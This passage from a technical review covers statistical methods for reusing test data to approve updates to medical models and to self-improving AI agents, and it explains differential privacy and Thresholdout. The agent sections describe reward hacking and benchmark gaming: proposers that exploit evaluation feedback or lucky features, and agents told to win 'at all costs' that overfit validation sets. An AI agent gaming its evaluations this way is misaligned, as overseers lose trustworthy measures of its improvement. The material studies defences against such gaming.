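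A second simulation compared how many useful updates each method approved. The developer retrained the model as new records arrived and could submit up to 15 updates for testing on a safety set of 800 records. To avoid wasting the error budget, the developer submitted an update only if its estimated chance of passing, calculated from other data, was at least 50%. After each approval, the required improvement over the original model rose by 0.01.

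The plain correction for the whole tree approved an average of two updates. Recycling raised this to 4.5, the fixed-sequence method to 5 and the hypothetical updates to 5.5. The final model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the hypothetical updates and 0.75 with the plain correction.

Most of the gain came from recycling, the simplest of the three improvements. Adding hypothetical updates brought only one more approval on average, and the developer has to train a second series of models. But the simulation favoured recycling, because most of the proposed updates were good and each pass released weight for the next test.

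### Predicting low blood pressure in intensive care

Feng and colleagues also tried the methods on real hospital records. The model predicted, 30 minutes ahead, whether an intensive care patient would have an episode of dangerously low blood pressure. They defined an episode as five minutes in which mean arterial pressure averaged below 65 mmHg. The model used the patient's age, sex, height and weight, together with current and recent readings of blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate.

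The team trained the first version on 40 hospital admissions. They then added one admission at a time, retrained the model, and tested up to 15 updates on a fixed set of 500 admissions. An update had to improve the AUC, and its average predicted risk had to be within 5 percentage points of the actual frequency of episodes. The second requirement was included because a model can rank patients correctly and still overestimate everyone's risk.

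Over 40 repetitions, the hypothetical updates again did best, followed by the fixed-sequence method. The differences were smaller than in the simulation because the models improved quickly at first and then levelled off, leaving fewer worthwhile updates to approve. The study shows the methods can work with a safety set of realistic size and a test with several requirements. It is weak evidence about errors because 40 repetitions are too few to measure an error rate near 10% and the developer did not try to exploit the verdicts.

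### Gradual decline through correct approvals

An error budget limits only wrong decisions. As with TRUST, a series of correct approvals can add up to a large loss in performance if each update is allowed to be slightly worse than the version before it. Statisticians call this tolerance a non-inferiority margin, and it is often reasonable, for example when an update makes the software much faster.

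Suppose a device detects 90% of dangerous episodes, and the approval standard allows each update to lower this figure by up to 2 percentage points. After ten updates, the device could detect only 70%. Stricter tests would not prevent this, because every update met the standard.

The remedy, which Lonkar also uses, is to change what the test compares. Feng and colleagues describe comparing each candidate with the original model or requiring it to be better than the latest approved version. Both options fit into the tree, because the history of passes and failures determines which version is the latest.

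The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the last modified version. One of its fictional examples is an alarm system for intensive care, whose manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms. The updated system may miss slightly more emergencies, as long as its detection rate stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. With a margin of 2 percentage points and an original detection rate of 90%, no series of correct approvals could lower the rate below 88%.

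The comparison with the last version guards against losing earlier improvements. If earlier updates had raised the detection rate to 95%, a new one could lower it to 88% and still be acceptable by the original standard. Requiring both comparisons does not use more of the error budget. An update that is unacceptable by either standard can be approved only if it passes the test for that standard, so each comparison can use the candidate's full share of the budget.

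## Self-improving agents tested on one fixed benchmark

A self-improving agent proposes changes to its own prompts, tools or code and keeps the ones that score well on a benchmark. A run can last hundreds of rounds, with several candidates in each, and many systems use the same tasks throughout. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested whether the resulting gains carry over to new tasks. It used automated search to improve harnesses, the code and prompts that connect a language model to its tools, on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.1. The harnesses improved on the tasks used for the search, but the average pass rate on 34 separate tasks was 63.2% both before and after.

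Self-improving agents accept useless changes partly because the usual rule keeps any change that raises the benchmark score. ZayxShawn hid one useful edit among noisy ones and let agents apply this rule on 40 reused problems. In a separate audit, 30% to 42% of the accepted changes brought no improvement. PACE, which requires each candidate to pass a betting test at the 5% level, accepted only the useful edit. But its guarantee covers each candidate separately, and ZayxShawn treats the effect of reusing the problems as an empirical question.

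*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for the whole run. Its method, REUSE, gives the agent only pass-or-fail feedback and divides one error budget among all possible decision histories, as in the tree argument for medical software. REUSE allows several candidates per round and does not require a fixed number of rounds.

### The two assumptions

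In each round, a proposer, such as a language model, submits K candidates. REUSE compares each one with the incumbent on a fixed evaluation set of n tasks, then either promotes one candidate to be the new incumbent or rejects them all. A promotion is false if the new version is no better than the old one on the population of tasks from which the evaluation set came. With probability at least 1 − α, the entire run contains no false promotions.

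The guarantee rests on two assumptions:

- **Independent evaluation set.** The tasks are a random sample from the population, independent of the starting agent, the development data and the proposer's own randomness.
- **Decision-only feedback.** The evaluation set can influence later candidates only through earlier promotion decisions.

The proposer may otherwise use any model and any other data. A promotion decision also reveals to the proposer which candidate won, so there are K + 1 possible answers in each round.

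### The test and its share of the error budget

When each task is scored as pass or fail, REUSE uses a paired sign test. It counts the tasks that only the candidate solves (wins) and those that only the incumbent solves (losses), and ignores the rest. If the candidate is no better, each disagreement is a win with probability at most one half. The test therefore calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce at least that many wins. With 100 disagreements, a candidate needs at least 59 wins to pass at the 5% level.

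The level must be much stricter than 5% because of the number of possible tests. Suppose p promotions have occurred before round t. They could have happened in C(t−1, p) different sets of rounds, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t−1. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories. Each history leads to K new candidates, and REUSE gives each of their tests the share

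δ(t, p) = α × w_t × v_p / (C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)).

The weights are w_t = 1/(t(t+1)) for the round and v_p = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) for the number of promotions. Multiplying δ(t, p) by the number of possible tests gives α × w_t × v_p. Each set of weights sums to 1, so the union bound keeps the family-wise error at or below α.

For example, take one candidate per round, α = 5% and the tenth round:

- With no earlier promotion, there is one possible history. The weights are 1/110 and 1/2, so the share is 0.05/220, or about 0.023%.
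- With one earlier promotion, there are nine possible histories. The weights are 1/110 and 1/6, so the share is 0.05/5,940, or about 0.00084%.

The second share is 27 times smaller. The extra histories account for a factor of nine and the change in v_p for a factor of three. An equal split over the full ten-round tree would give every test about 0.005%, so REUSE's tests are easier to pass than under an equal split when an agent has had no success yet, and harder after a promotion. With Hoeffding's bound on the 1,000 safety records, the two shares would allow 35 and 23 harmful records, and the equal split would allow 29.

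In the experiments, REUSE uses half of each share for the sign test. With 100 disagreements, the candidate in the tenth round then needs 69 wins if there was no earlier promotion and 73 if there was one. With eight candidates per round, these thresholds rise to 72 and 77.

REUSE uses the other half for a lower confidence bound on the size of the improvement. If several candidates pass, it promotes the one with the largest measured gain and adds that candidate's lower bound to a running total, counting a negative bound as zero. Because the true gains from successive promotions add up to the total gain over the starting agent, the running total is a lower bound on overall improvement, with the same 1 − α guarantee. REUSE hides this total from the proposer because it would reveal more about the evaluation set than the decisions do.

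The running total subtracts a safety margin at every promotion, so Sun and colleagues add a second bound that compares the current agent directly with the starting agent. This bound subtracts only one margin but requires its own error budget.

### Why later candidates must improve more

The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2d × ln(2/δ(t, p)) / n),

where d is the share of tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent get different results. With 1,000 tasks, disagreement on 10% of them and one candidate per round, the tenth round requires an improvement of about 4.3 percentage points if nothing has passed and 5.0 points after one promotion. By round 100, the figures are 5.2 points with no promotions and 8.3 points after five. Success therefore raises the bar much more than failure does. An evaluation set four times as large would halve all these figures.

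Sun and colleagues prove that some increase of this kind is unavoidable for rules that promote a candidate when its measured gain, in standard errors, exceeds a threshold fixed in advance for each round and number of promotions. The simplest way to defeat a low threshold is to submit many candidates with no real advantage. After t rounds of K such candidates each, the highest-scoring one will appear, by chance, to beat the incumbent by about √(2 ln(tK)) standard errors.

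A cleverer proposer uses promotions to learn about the evaluation set. Each candidate combines an irrelevant feature with a real improvement small enough that the candidate passes only if the feature happens to look good on the evaluation set. Each promotion is correct, but it also identifies a lucky feature. After P promotions, the proposer submits a candidate that uses all P lucky features and contains no new improvement. If each feature looks better than it is by two standard errors, 25 of them together look better by ten standard errors, because the lucky gains add up faster than the noise.

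To resist this strategy, the threshold must grow roughly as √(2P × ln(Kt/P)) standard errors. REUSE's threshold grows at about the same rate, so its strictness after many promotions is at least partly necessary. The proof uses graded scores and covers only threshold rules, so a different rule might do better on pass-or-fail tasks.

### The experiment on forest data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE by improving a classifier on Covertype, a public data set about forests. The classifier predicts whether a patch of land has one particular type of cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the classifier, each altering at most two settings. The team ran every method with 30 random seeds and with evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. They estimated true improvement on 50,000 other examples.

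The experiments compared REUSE with seven other rules for promoting candidates. Five of them promote the candidate with the largest measured gain, however small. Of these five, Best-of-K always edits the incumbent. SICA-style, DGM-style, Elite and Niche-elite imitate published systems that also draw on earlier versions. The other two rules use statistical tests. PACE-style tests every candidate at the 5% level, and Bonferroni-style, modelled on the Statistical Gödel Machines, divides the 5% equally among the 1,600 possible comparisons.

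In the table, gain is the final improvement in accuracy over the starting classifier, in percentage points with standard errors. Overstatement is how much the evaluation set exaggerates that gain.

| Rule | Gain, 2,000 examples | False promotions | Overstatement | Gain, 10,000 examples | False promotions | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.04 ± 0.08 | 75 of 390 | 0.43 | 7.19 ± 0.06 | 71 of 426 | 0.15 |
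| SICA-style | 6.36 ± 0.18 | 72 of 370 | 0.34 | 6.56 ± 0.16 | 62 of 376 | 0.14 |
| DGM-style | 3.89 ± 0.17 | 34 of 193 | 0.06 | 4.03 ± 0.18 | 18 of 217 | 0.01 |
| Elite | 6.72 ± 0.14 | 89 of 429 | 0.47 | 6.85 ± 0.12 | 59 of 410 | 0.16 |
| Niche-elite | 6.46 ± 0.15 | 71 of 370 | 0.40 | 6.37 ± 0.15 | 44 of 373 | 0.13 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 ± 0.19 | 4 of 193 | 0.31 | 7.23 ± 0.02 | 3 of 243 | 0.10 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 ± 0.37 | 0 of 38 | 0.21 | 6.90 ± 0.12 | 0 of 194 | 0.10 |
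| REUSE | 7.02 ± 0.26 | 0 of 97 | 0.05 | 7.19 ± 0.13 | 0 of 177 | 0.06 |

Elite with 2,000 examples had the highest share of false promotions, 20.7%, and REUSE reduced the share to zero. REUSE's average gain was within 0.04 points of the best rule's at both sizes. With 2,000 examples, though, four unusually successful runs, which gained 9.7 to 10.8 points, raised REUSE's average. The other 26 runs averaged 6.5 points, somewhat less than Best-of-K.

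Bonferroni-style also made no false promotions, even though it doesn't correct for adaptive dependence. With 2,000 examples, it gained much less than REUSE. The more likely explanation is that REUSE used the evaluation set far less often, though counting histories might also be more efficient than an equal split. REUSE first built up changes on development data and submitted a draft only when those data showed a clear gain. In ten further runs with the same settings, it tested about 4.3 candidates per run.

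Only those tests count as rounds in REUSE's allocation, and K is 1 because the agent tests one candidate at a time. The first test therefore runs at a level of about 0.6%, and a fourth test after three promotions runs at about 0.006%. Bonferroni-style ran every test at 0.003%. When Sun and colleagues made REUSE test one candidate in every round, it made 30 promotions in 30 runs with 2,000 examples, compared with 38 for Bonferroni-style. With 10,000 examples, it made 100, compared with 194. So an agent with good development data can save most of its error budget by testing rarely.

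The proposers also had different information, since only REUSE withheld the evaluation scores. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of feedback, screening and the test. A separate experiment weakened the screening to isolate the test's effect. Over ten runs, the test rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the incumbent and accepted 47 that were better. Without the test, the agent made six false promotions.

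The 30 error-free runs at each size, like the 30 trials of HC-RLHF, rule out only error rates above about 9.5%. The lower bounds on total improvement also held in every run, but they were conservative. With 2,000 examples, the running total averaged 0.9 points and the direct bound averaged 3.1, compared with a true gain of 7.0. With 10,000 examples, the averages were 2.7 and 5.3, compared with a true gain of 7.2.

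Best-of-K made many false promotions but ended with about the same accuracy as REUSE, so they did little lasting harm here. The worst single promotion by any rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. False promotions would be more serious if people used the agent between rounds.

### A similar theorem for agents that repair software

In *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) count histories in much the same way for agents that fix software bugs. Their method, VALVE, leaves the language model unchanged and adds written lessons from past tasks to a memory bank. It tries each new set of lessons on the same 50 tasks, three times per task, and accepts the set if the pass rate rises by at least 2 points.

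Their theorem requires a maximum number of tests, T, fixed in advance. If the kth acceptance comes at test t, the earlier k−1 acceptances can fall anywhere in the previous t−1 tests. The number of updates that could be the kth one accepted is therefore at most

N_k = C(0, k−1) + C(1, k−1) + … + C(T−1, k−1),

which equals C(T, k). The theorem allots an error of δ/(k(k+1)) to the kth acceptance and divides it equally among these N_k possibilities. With T = 10 and δ = 5%, each of the ten possible first acceptances gets 0.25%, and each of the 45 possible second ones gets about 0.019%.

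With probability at least 1 − δ, the true gain of every accepted update is then at least its measured gain minus a margin. The margin comes from Bennett's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that accounts for variance. With small test sets, the margin is larger than the measured gain, so the theorem limits how much harm an accepted update can do but doesn't show that it helped.

Li and colleagues calculate that they would need 136 tasks to limit the loss from each of up to seven accepted updates to 10 points, assuming 60 tests and a measured gain of 5.8 points per accepted update. Their experiments used only 50 tasks, for which the same formula gives a limit of about 27 points on the loss from a seventh update. They describe the 2-point requirement as "an empirical acceptance margin rather than a confidence level".

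The filter was still useful in practice. The team ran three language models on four software projects, with about 1,000 tasks in each run. On separate tasks, the pass rate rose by an average of 14.9 points with the filter and 0.9 without it. The average drop from the best result to the final one was 1.5 points with the filter and 6.1 without it. However, the paper mentions "validation-derived reflection feedback", and if this gives the agent more information than the verdicts do, the theorem does not cover these runs.

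### When the assumptions fail

Many self-improving agents see their benchmark scores, which breaks the second assumption. The simplest remedy is to withhold the scores, and this may barely affect the agents' performance. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents developed models for eight data sets, including image classification and language modelling. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the best so far did as well as, or slightly better than, agents that saw exact scores. REUSE usually fails a candidate that is only slightly better, so its verdicts give agents less guidance than the verdicts in that study.

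Bertran and colleagues also count histories to obtain a guarantee. With 5,000 validation examples and at most 50 submissions, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. They showed the danger of fuller access by letting agents see the validation examples and telling them to maximise accuracy at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data.

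TRUST lets the proposer learn from earlier test results and relies on a correction whose size the user has to guess. Gao and colleagues varied this correction on one question-answering benchmark. Without it, 23% of accepted updates brought no improvement, compared with 10% at the default setting and none at three times the default. But a larger correction makes every test stricter, so these figures don't show how much of the error came from reuse.

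The first assumption fails if the language model saw the evaluation tasks during its training. It could then propose changes that suit those tasks without any feedback, and counting decisions would offer no protection. Bertran and colleagues think it unlikely that their agents relied on memorised data, partly because performance improved gradually over many attempts, but they recommend using data collected after the model's training ended. Although the Covertype data set dates from 1998, the risk was small in that experiment because the proposer could only adjust a short list of settings. An agent that rewrites its own code or prompts has many more ways to use memorised data.

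Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the population the evaluation set represents. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes shortcuts that work throughout a benchmark because they exploit a regularity in its set-up. Such a shortcut also works on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, so REUSE could correctly certify an improvement that disappears elsewhere. The paper proposes keeping the held-out tasks but changing the set-up, and treating a large drop in the gain as a warning.

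Real populations also change over time, as users bring new kinds of tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest refreshing the evaluation set periodically but leave the details to future work. They also leave open how to control safety alongside performance. REUSE could also require each candidate to pass a safety test, run at the same level as the sign test. As with the two comparisons for medical devices, requiring both tests would not increase the total error.

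## The reusable holdout: reporting scores from the same data with added noise

Pass-or-fail feedback protects the safety data but gives the learner little information for improving a failed candidate. A candidate that narrowly exceeds the harm limit may need only a small adjustment, while one with twice the permitted harm probably needs a different approach, yet the learner receives the same result for both. Exact scores would distinguish them, but a learner can exploit those scores to fit its candidates to the safety records.

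In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a compromise in which the learner may see scores from held-out data, provided that a randomised procedure computes them and no single record has much influence on the result. This condition, called differential privacy, comes from research on protecting the people whose records are in a database.

### Differential privacy

Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a data set and produces an output, such as a noisy score. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outputs,

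Pr(M(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(S′) ∈ O).

The probabilities come only from M's random choices, since both data sets are fixed. With ε = 0.1, changing one record can make an output at most 10.5% more likely. A weaker version of the definition adds a small constant η to the right-hand side to allow for rare exceptions.

A tester can satisfy the definition by adding Laplace noise to the average score. Changing one record moves an average over 1,000 records by at most 0.001. Laplace noise of scale b has a density proportional to exp(−|x|/b), so shifting it by 0.001 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(0.001/b). With b = 0.01, that factor is exp(0.1), so the reported score is 0.1-differentially private, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

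Anything the learner works out from a private output is private to the same degree, as long as the learner doesn't look at the data again. This includes the next candidate, however the learner chooses it. Privacy losses add up across outputs, so 100 scores with ε = 0.01 each have a total ε of at most 1. If the tester accepts a one-in-a-million exception, a tighter bound lowers this total to 0.54, because the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of scores.

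### Why a private score cannot be used to overfit

Suppose a learner has seen only ε-differentially private scores and uses them to choose a candidate. The following argument, which Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, trace to the computer scientist Frank McSherry, compares the candidate's harm on the safety data with its true harm rate:

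1. Pick any safety record, say number 17. Imagine replacing it with a fresh record from the same source and running the whole process again.
2. The candidate from this second run has had no contact with the original record 17. On average, its chance of causing harm on that record therefore equals its true harm rate.
3. The two runs used data sets that differ in one record, so no candidate is more than e^ε times as likely in one run as in the other. The first candidate's chance of causing harm on record 17 is therefore at least e^(−ε) times the average true harm rate.
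4. The same holds for every other record, and so for the average over all of them.

The expected observed harm is at least e^(−ε) times the expected true harm. If ε is 0.1 and the true rate averages 12%, the observed rate must average at least 10.9%. The candidate that memorised all 1,000 safety records had an observed rate of zero and a true rate of about 50%, so no private procedure could reliably produce such a candidate.

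This result concerns averages, but a safety test needs a bound that holds with high probability. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues derive one from a limit on how much an output can reveal about the whole data set. Replacing a data set's n records one at a time can turn it into any other data set of the same size, and each replacement changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε. Seeing the output can therefore make a particular data set at most e^(εn) times as likely as before. The logarithm of the largest such factor is called the max-information.

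For a candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the data understate its harm by τ or more to exp(−2τ²n). When the learner chooses the candidate from private outputs, this probability can be at most e^(εn) times larger. If ε = τ², it is at most exp(−τ²n). A more careful argument, which uses the independence of the records, allows the much larger value ε = τ and gives

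Pr(true harm exceeds observed harm by τ or more) ≤ 3 exp(−τ²n).

With 1,000 records and a 5% error, the margin is 6.4 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a candidate fixed in advance.

Jung and colleagues found a shorter proof based on a thought experiment. In it, the tester reports all the scores and then draws a new data set at random from those that could have produced them, in proportion to how likely each is to be the original. Given the scores, the new data set and the original have the same distribution, so if the scores are reliably close to the averages on the original, they must also be close to the averages on the new one. Privacy ensures that the scores barely change which data sets are likely, so the averages on the new data set are close to the true rates. The reported scores are therefore close to the true rates too.

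### Thresholdout, line by line

If the tester adds noise to every score, the privacy loss grows with every attempt. Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, limits this loss by releasing new scores only when the training data are misleading. The learner has full access to a training set, while the tester keeps the holdout set, which here is the safety data. A safety test scores a candidate's harm on each record between 0 and 1.

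The tester chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, which is separate from the error budget. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. When the learner submits a candidate, stop if B has reached zero. Otherwise compute the candidate's average harm on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. Add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4σ to the noisy threshold, for this comparison only.
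4. If the difference between the two averages is no larger than the result, return the training average.
5. If the difference is larger, return the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale σ. Reduce B by one and draw new noise for the threshold.

Suppose T is 4 percentage points and the noise is small. A candidate causes harm on 7% of the training records and 8% of the holdout records. The learner gets back the 7% it already had, which shows only that the two rates are close. If the holdout rate were 13%, the learner would get a number near 13%, and the budget would fall by one.

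Without noise on the threshold, a learner could submit slightly different candidates until the answer switched between the training and holdout sets, and so work out the holdout average. With the noise, the privacy loss depends on how often the difference exceeds the threshold, not on how many candidates the learner submits. The whole run is 2B/(σn)-differentially private.

### How many records it needs

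In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, the same team proves how large the holdout set must be. Let m be the number of candidates, τ the tolerance for each answer and δ the permitted error for the whole run. The tester sets T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is then within τ of the true rate, provided that n is at least a constant times

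(ln(m/δ) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/δ)/τ))}.

The algorithm also keeps answering as long as fewer than B candidates have a training average that is wrong by more than τ/2.

The first factor is the number of records needed for m candidates fixed in advance. It grows only with the logarithm of m, so the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of records. The second factor is how many times more records are needed when the choice of candidates depends on earlier results. It grows with B at first and later only with about the square root of B, so the number of overfitted candidates can grow almost as fast as n². Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of records needed.

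The constant is very large. The full version of the paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), contains the details needed to work it out. For small B, the requirement comes to

n ≥ 1,536 × B × ln(4m/δ) / τ².

With ten candidates, B = 1, δ = 5% and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, Thresholdout requires about 1.03 million records. Testing each candidate on its own fresh records would give the same tolerance with about 300 records per candidate, or 3,000 in total. The developer in the running example would need a tolerance of 3 points to pass a candidate with 7% harm, which requires 11.4 million records with Thresholdout. With 1,000 records, the guaranteed tolerance is meaningless because it is above 100 points.

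Fresh testing needs new data for every candidate, so Thresholdout needs less data in total once there are enough candidates. If B is 1, that point comes at about 3,250 candidates. The theorem is therefore more useful to a large research community working on one big data set than to a developer with ten attempts.

### Limiting the length of the answers

Dwork and colleagues also describe a method that needs no noise. Like the tree of decision histories for medical software, it relies on counting. If the answers can be written in k bits, they can have led to at most 2^k different next candidates.

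The SparseValidate algorithm lets the learner ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout set, where "yes" means a result failed validation. It limits the total number of questions and the number of "yes" answers. If at most two of the first 99 answers are "yes", there are 4,951 possible sequences of answers, compared with about 6 × 10^29 without the limit. A learner whose results usually pass validation can therefore ask many questions with little added risk of overfitting to the holdout set.

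SparseValidate can also handle questions that aren't about an average of bounded scores. For example, a tester could refit a model on the holdout set and check whether its settings resemble those found on the training set. Differential privacy would be harder to apply to that check, because one record might change the result a lot. The drawback of SparseValidate is that it doesn't give the learner the correct value after a failure.

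A simple extension allows L possible answers instead of two, and each such answer multiplies the number of histories by up to L. Rounding can therefore substitute for noise, because it leaves fewer possible answers. On 1,000 records, rounding a score to the nearest percentage point reduces the number of possible values from about 1,000 to about 100. Approximate max-information, a version of the earlier measure that ignores rare outcomes, applies to both methods, so a tester can combine noisy scores and short answers in one run and still calculate the total risk.

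### An experiment on data with nothing to learn

Dwork and colleagues used artificial data to demonstrate the danger of ordinary reuse. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen at random from two equally likely values, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. Because the variables were unrelated to the labels, no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data.

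A simulated analyst selected variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and holdout sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then took the k selected variables with the strongest correlations in the training set and used their combined vote to predict each label.

With k = 500, the classifier's apparent accuracy, averaged over 100 runs, was more than 63% on both the training set and the holdout set. Its true accuracy was 50%. Each variable has about a 5% chance of passing both checks by luck, so about 500 of the 10,000 do. Each one fits the holdout labels only very slightly, but the effects add up, and a normal approximation predicts an apparent accuracy of 63%.

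The team then repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, using a threshold of 0.04 and a noise setting of 0.01. The analyst no longer overfitted the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was a valid estimate. It could still be off by up to 4 percentage points, because Thresholdout returns the training accuracy whenever it is within about 4 points of the holdout accuracy.

In another version, 20 of the variables had a weak but real connection with the label. A vote of exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier, so it had not hidden all the useful information.

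The experiment shows that the idea can work with far fewer records than the theorem requires, but it doesn't test the theorem. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold and noise were smaller than the proof requires, and that the noise was Gaussian, which the proof doesn't cover. With 10,000 holdout records and one query per variable, the theorem would give no guarantee. The analyst also followed a common procedure and did not deliberately try to defeat the algorithm.

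### Turning the reported score into a safety test

To use Thresholdout as a safety test, the tester adds the tolerance τ to the reported harm rate and passes the candidate if the total is below 10%. The verdict depends only on the reported rate, which the learner already has, so it reveals nothing more about the safety data. Once B reaches zero, the tester returns NSF for every later candidate.

Much of the tolerance comes from the threshold. When Thresholdout returns the training average, the true rate may differ from it by the threshold (3τ/4), the noise on the threshold (up to τ/8) and the sampling error of the safety data (up to τ/8). When it returns a noisy average from the safety data, the threshold adds no error, and the proof limits the noise to τ/48 and the sampling error to τ/8, or about 0.15τ in total. With a τ of 10 points, a reported harm rate of 7% has an upper bound of 17%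 if it comes from the training set but only 8.5% if it comes from the safety data. Confirming a training average therefore uses up little of the safety data, but it gives little information about whether a candidate close to the limit is under it.

A safety test also needs to guard only against underestimating harm. In the one-sided version of Thresholdout, the budget falls only when harm on the safety data exceeds harm on the training data by more than the noisy threshold. If the training data make a candidate look more harmful than it is, the learner gets that overestimate, which cannot cause an unsafe release.

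With only 1,000 safety records, a simpler design works better. The tester uses the exact safety average to decide whether a candidate passes, but reports only a rounded or noisy score after each failure. The learner stops at the first pass, so these pass-or-fail decisions need no further correction.

For K attempts, the rounded version needs a union bound over 1 + 100 + … + 100^(K−1) possible candidates. The noisy version allows each attempt an error probability of δ/K, so its margin τ solves 3 exp(−τ²n) = δ/K. To keep the total privacy loss from the K − 1 reported scores at or below τ, the Laplace noise needs a scale of (K − 1)/(τn).

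The table shows the largest number of harmful records a candidate can have and still pass, for a total error of 5%. The last column is the standard deviation of the noise, in percentage points.

| Attempts | Limit, pass or fail only | Limit, rounded scores | Limit, noisy scores | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 38 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 54 | 21 | 27 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 53 | 8 | 25 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 52 | none can pass | 24 | 7.5 |
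| 10 | 48 | none can pass | 20 | 15.9 |

With two attempts, rounding is better than adding noise because the score is accurate to half a point and the test is easier to pass. With three or more, adding noise makes the test easier to pass than rounding does, but the scores become less useful. With ten, a learner could hardly use the noisy scores to distinguish a candidate with 12% harm from one with 25%.

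The developer may do better by asking for a detailed score only once. If the tester reports a rounded score after the first failure and only verdicts after that, there are at most 901 possible candidates across ten attempts, so each can pass with up to 30 harmful records.

### What no method can do

Some limit on reusing the data is unavoidable for computationally efficient methods. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no such method with n records can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptively chosen queries about how common some property is in the population. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to the order of n². A method that adds independent noise to each answer can handle nearly that many accurately, so in this general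 setting no efficient method can do much better.

Both proofs construct an analyst who knows the population but not which records are in the sample. The analyst's queries are based on fingerprinting codes, which were invented to trace pirated films to the customers who leaked them. Accurate answers to these queries gradually reveal which records are in the sample. Once the analyst has identified nearly all of them, the analyst can easily construct a query on which the sample does not represent the population. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs roughly n² queries to identify each record, while Steinke and Ullman's can identify almost the whole sample with roughly n² queries in total.

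The results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also require records with enough attributes that the sample covers only a tiny part of the possible combinations. If the number of attributes is on the order of n², the limit applies even to procedures with unlimited computing time. Thresholdout can handle exponentially many candidates without contradicting these results because it gives a new estimate for only a few of them.

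For 1,000 records, n² is a million, far more attempts than a developer is likely to make. The large constants in the guarantees are a more immediate obstacle.

### Tighter guarantees

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this research had barely affected practice, because the proven guarantees beat splitting the data only when the data set was enormous. Their own proof improves the constants considerably, but for ten queries on 1,000 records with Gaussian noise, their formula still gives a margin of about 48 percentage points. For a tolerance of 10 points, adding noise requires less data than splitting only above roughly 300 queries and 150,000 records.

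Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, examined how much of the problem comes from loose proofs. They designed a query to produce the largest possible error on 5,000 records. For Gaussian noise, the proven bound was within a factor of 2.5 of the error they achieved, even after 50,000 queries, so a better proof could not tighten it much. For Thresholdout, the gap was much larger and grew with the number of queries. Its guarantee may therefore be far too pessimistic, although a different query might also produce a larger error.

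Their alternative, Guess and Check, tests each answer on a separate holdout set instead of relying on a worst-case bound. Any method, including Thresholdout, may use another part of the data to guess an answer and a margin of error. If the guess passes the check, the analyst receives it unchanged. If it fails, the analyst receives a rounded holdout answer, and later checks become stricter, much as REUSE's tests do after a promotion. For the tenth query, if no earlier guess has failed, the allowed error probability is about 0.018% out of a total of 5%, which gives a two-sided margin of 6.8 points on 1,000 holdout records.

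In a simulation with up to 40,000 queries, Guess and Check did better than splitting the data once there were about 2,000 records. With at least 8,000 records, using Thresholdout for the guesses allowed nearly 100 times as many queries as using Gaussian noise. At these sizes, the best bounds for either method alone gave no useful guarantee. The result is encouraging, but most of the simulated queries did not depend on earlier answers, and each method was tuned to this series of queries.

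Other researchers have changed the form of the test. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method for confirming a much more general class of hypotheses than Thresholdout can handle. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) uses a measure of how flexible the tested functions are as a group to decide when to stop testing. It reports that this method needs almost a thousand times fewer records than Thresholdout with B = 1.

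The best choice also depends on how many rounds of queries are chosen using earlier answers. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), Gaussian noise works well when there are many such rounds, while data splitting or the reusable holdout can give lower error when there are few. A developer with ten attempts has at most ten rounds, however many measurements each attempt involves.

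### Several scores at once

Safety reports often give separate results for several kinds of harm, which can undo the protection that limited feedback provides. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study testers that report only the best result so far, the principle behind a leaderboard method called the Ladder. When testers report a single score, the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

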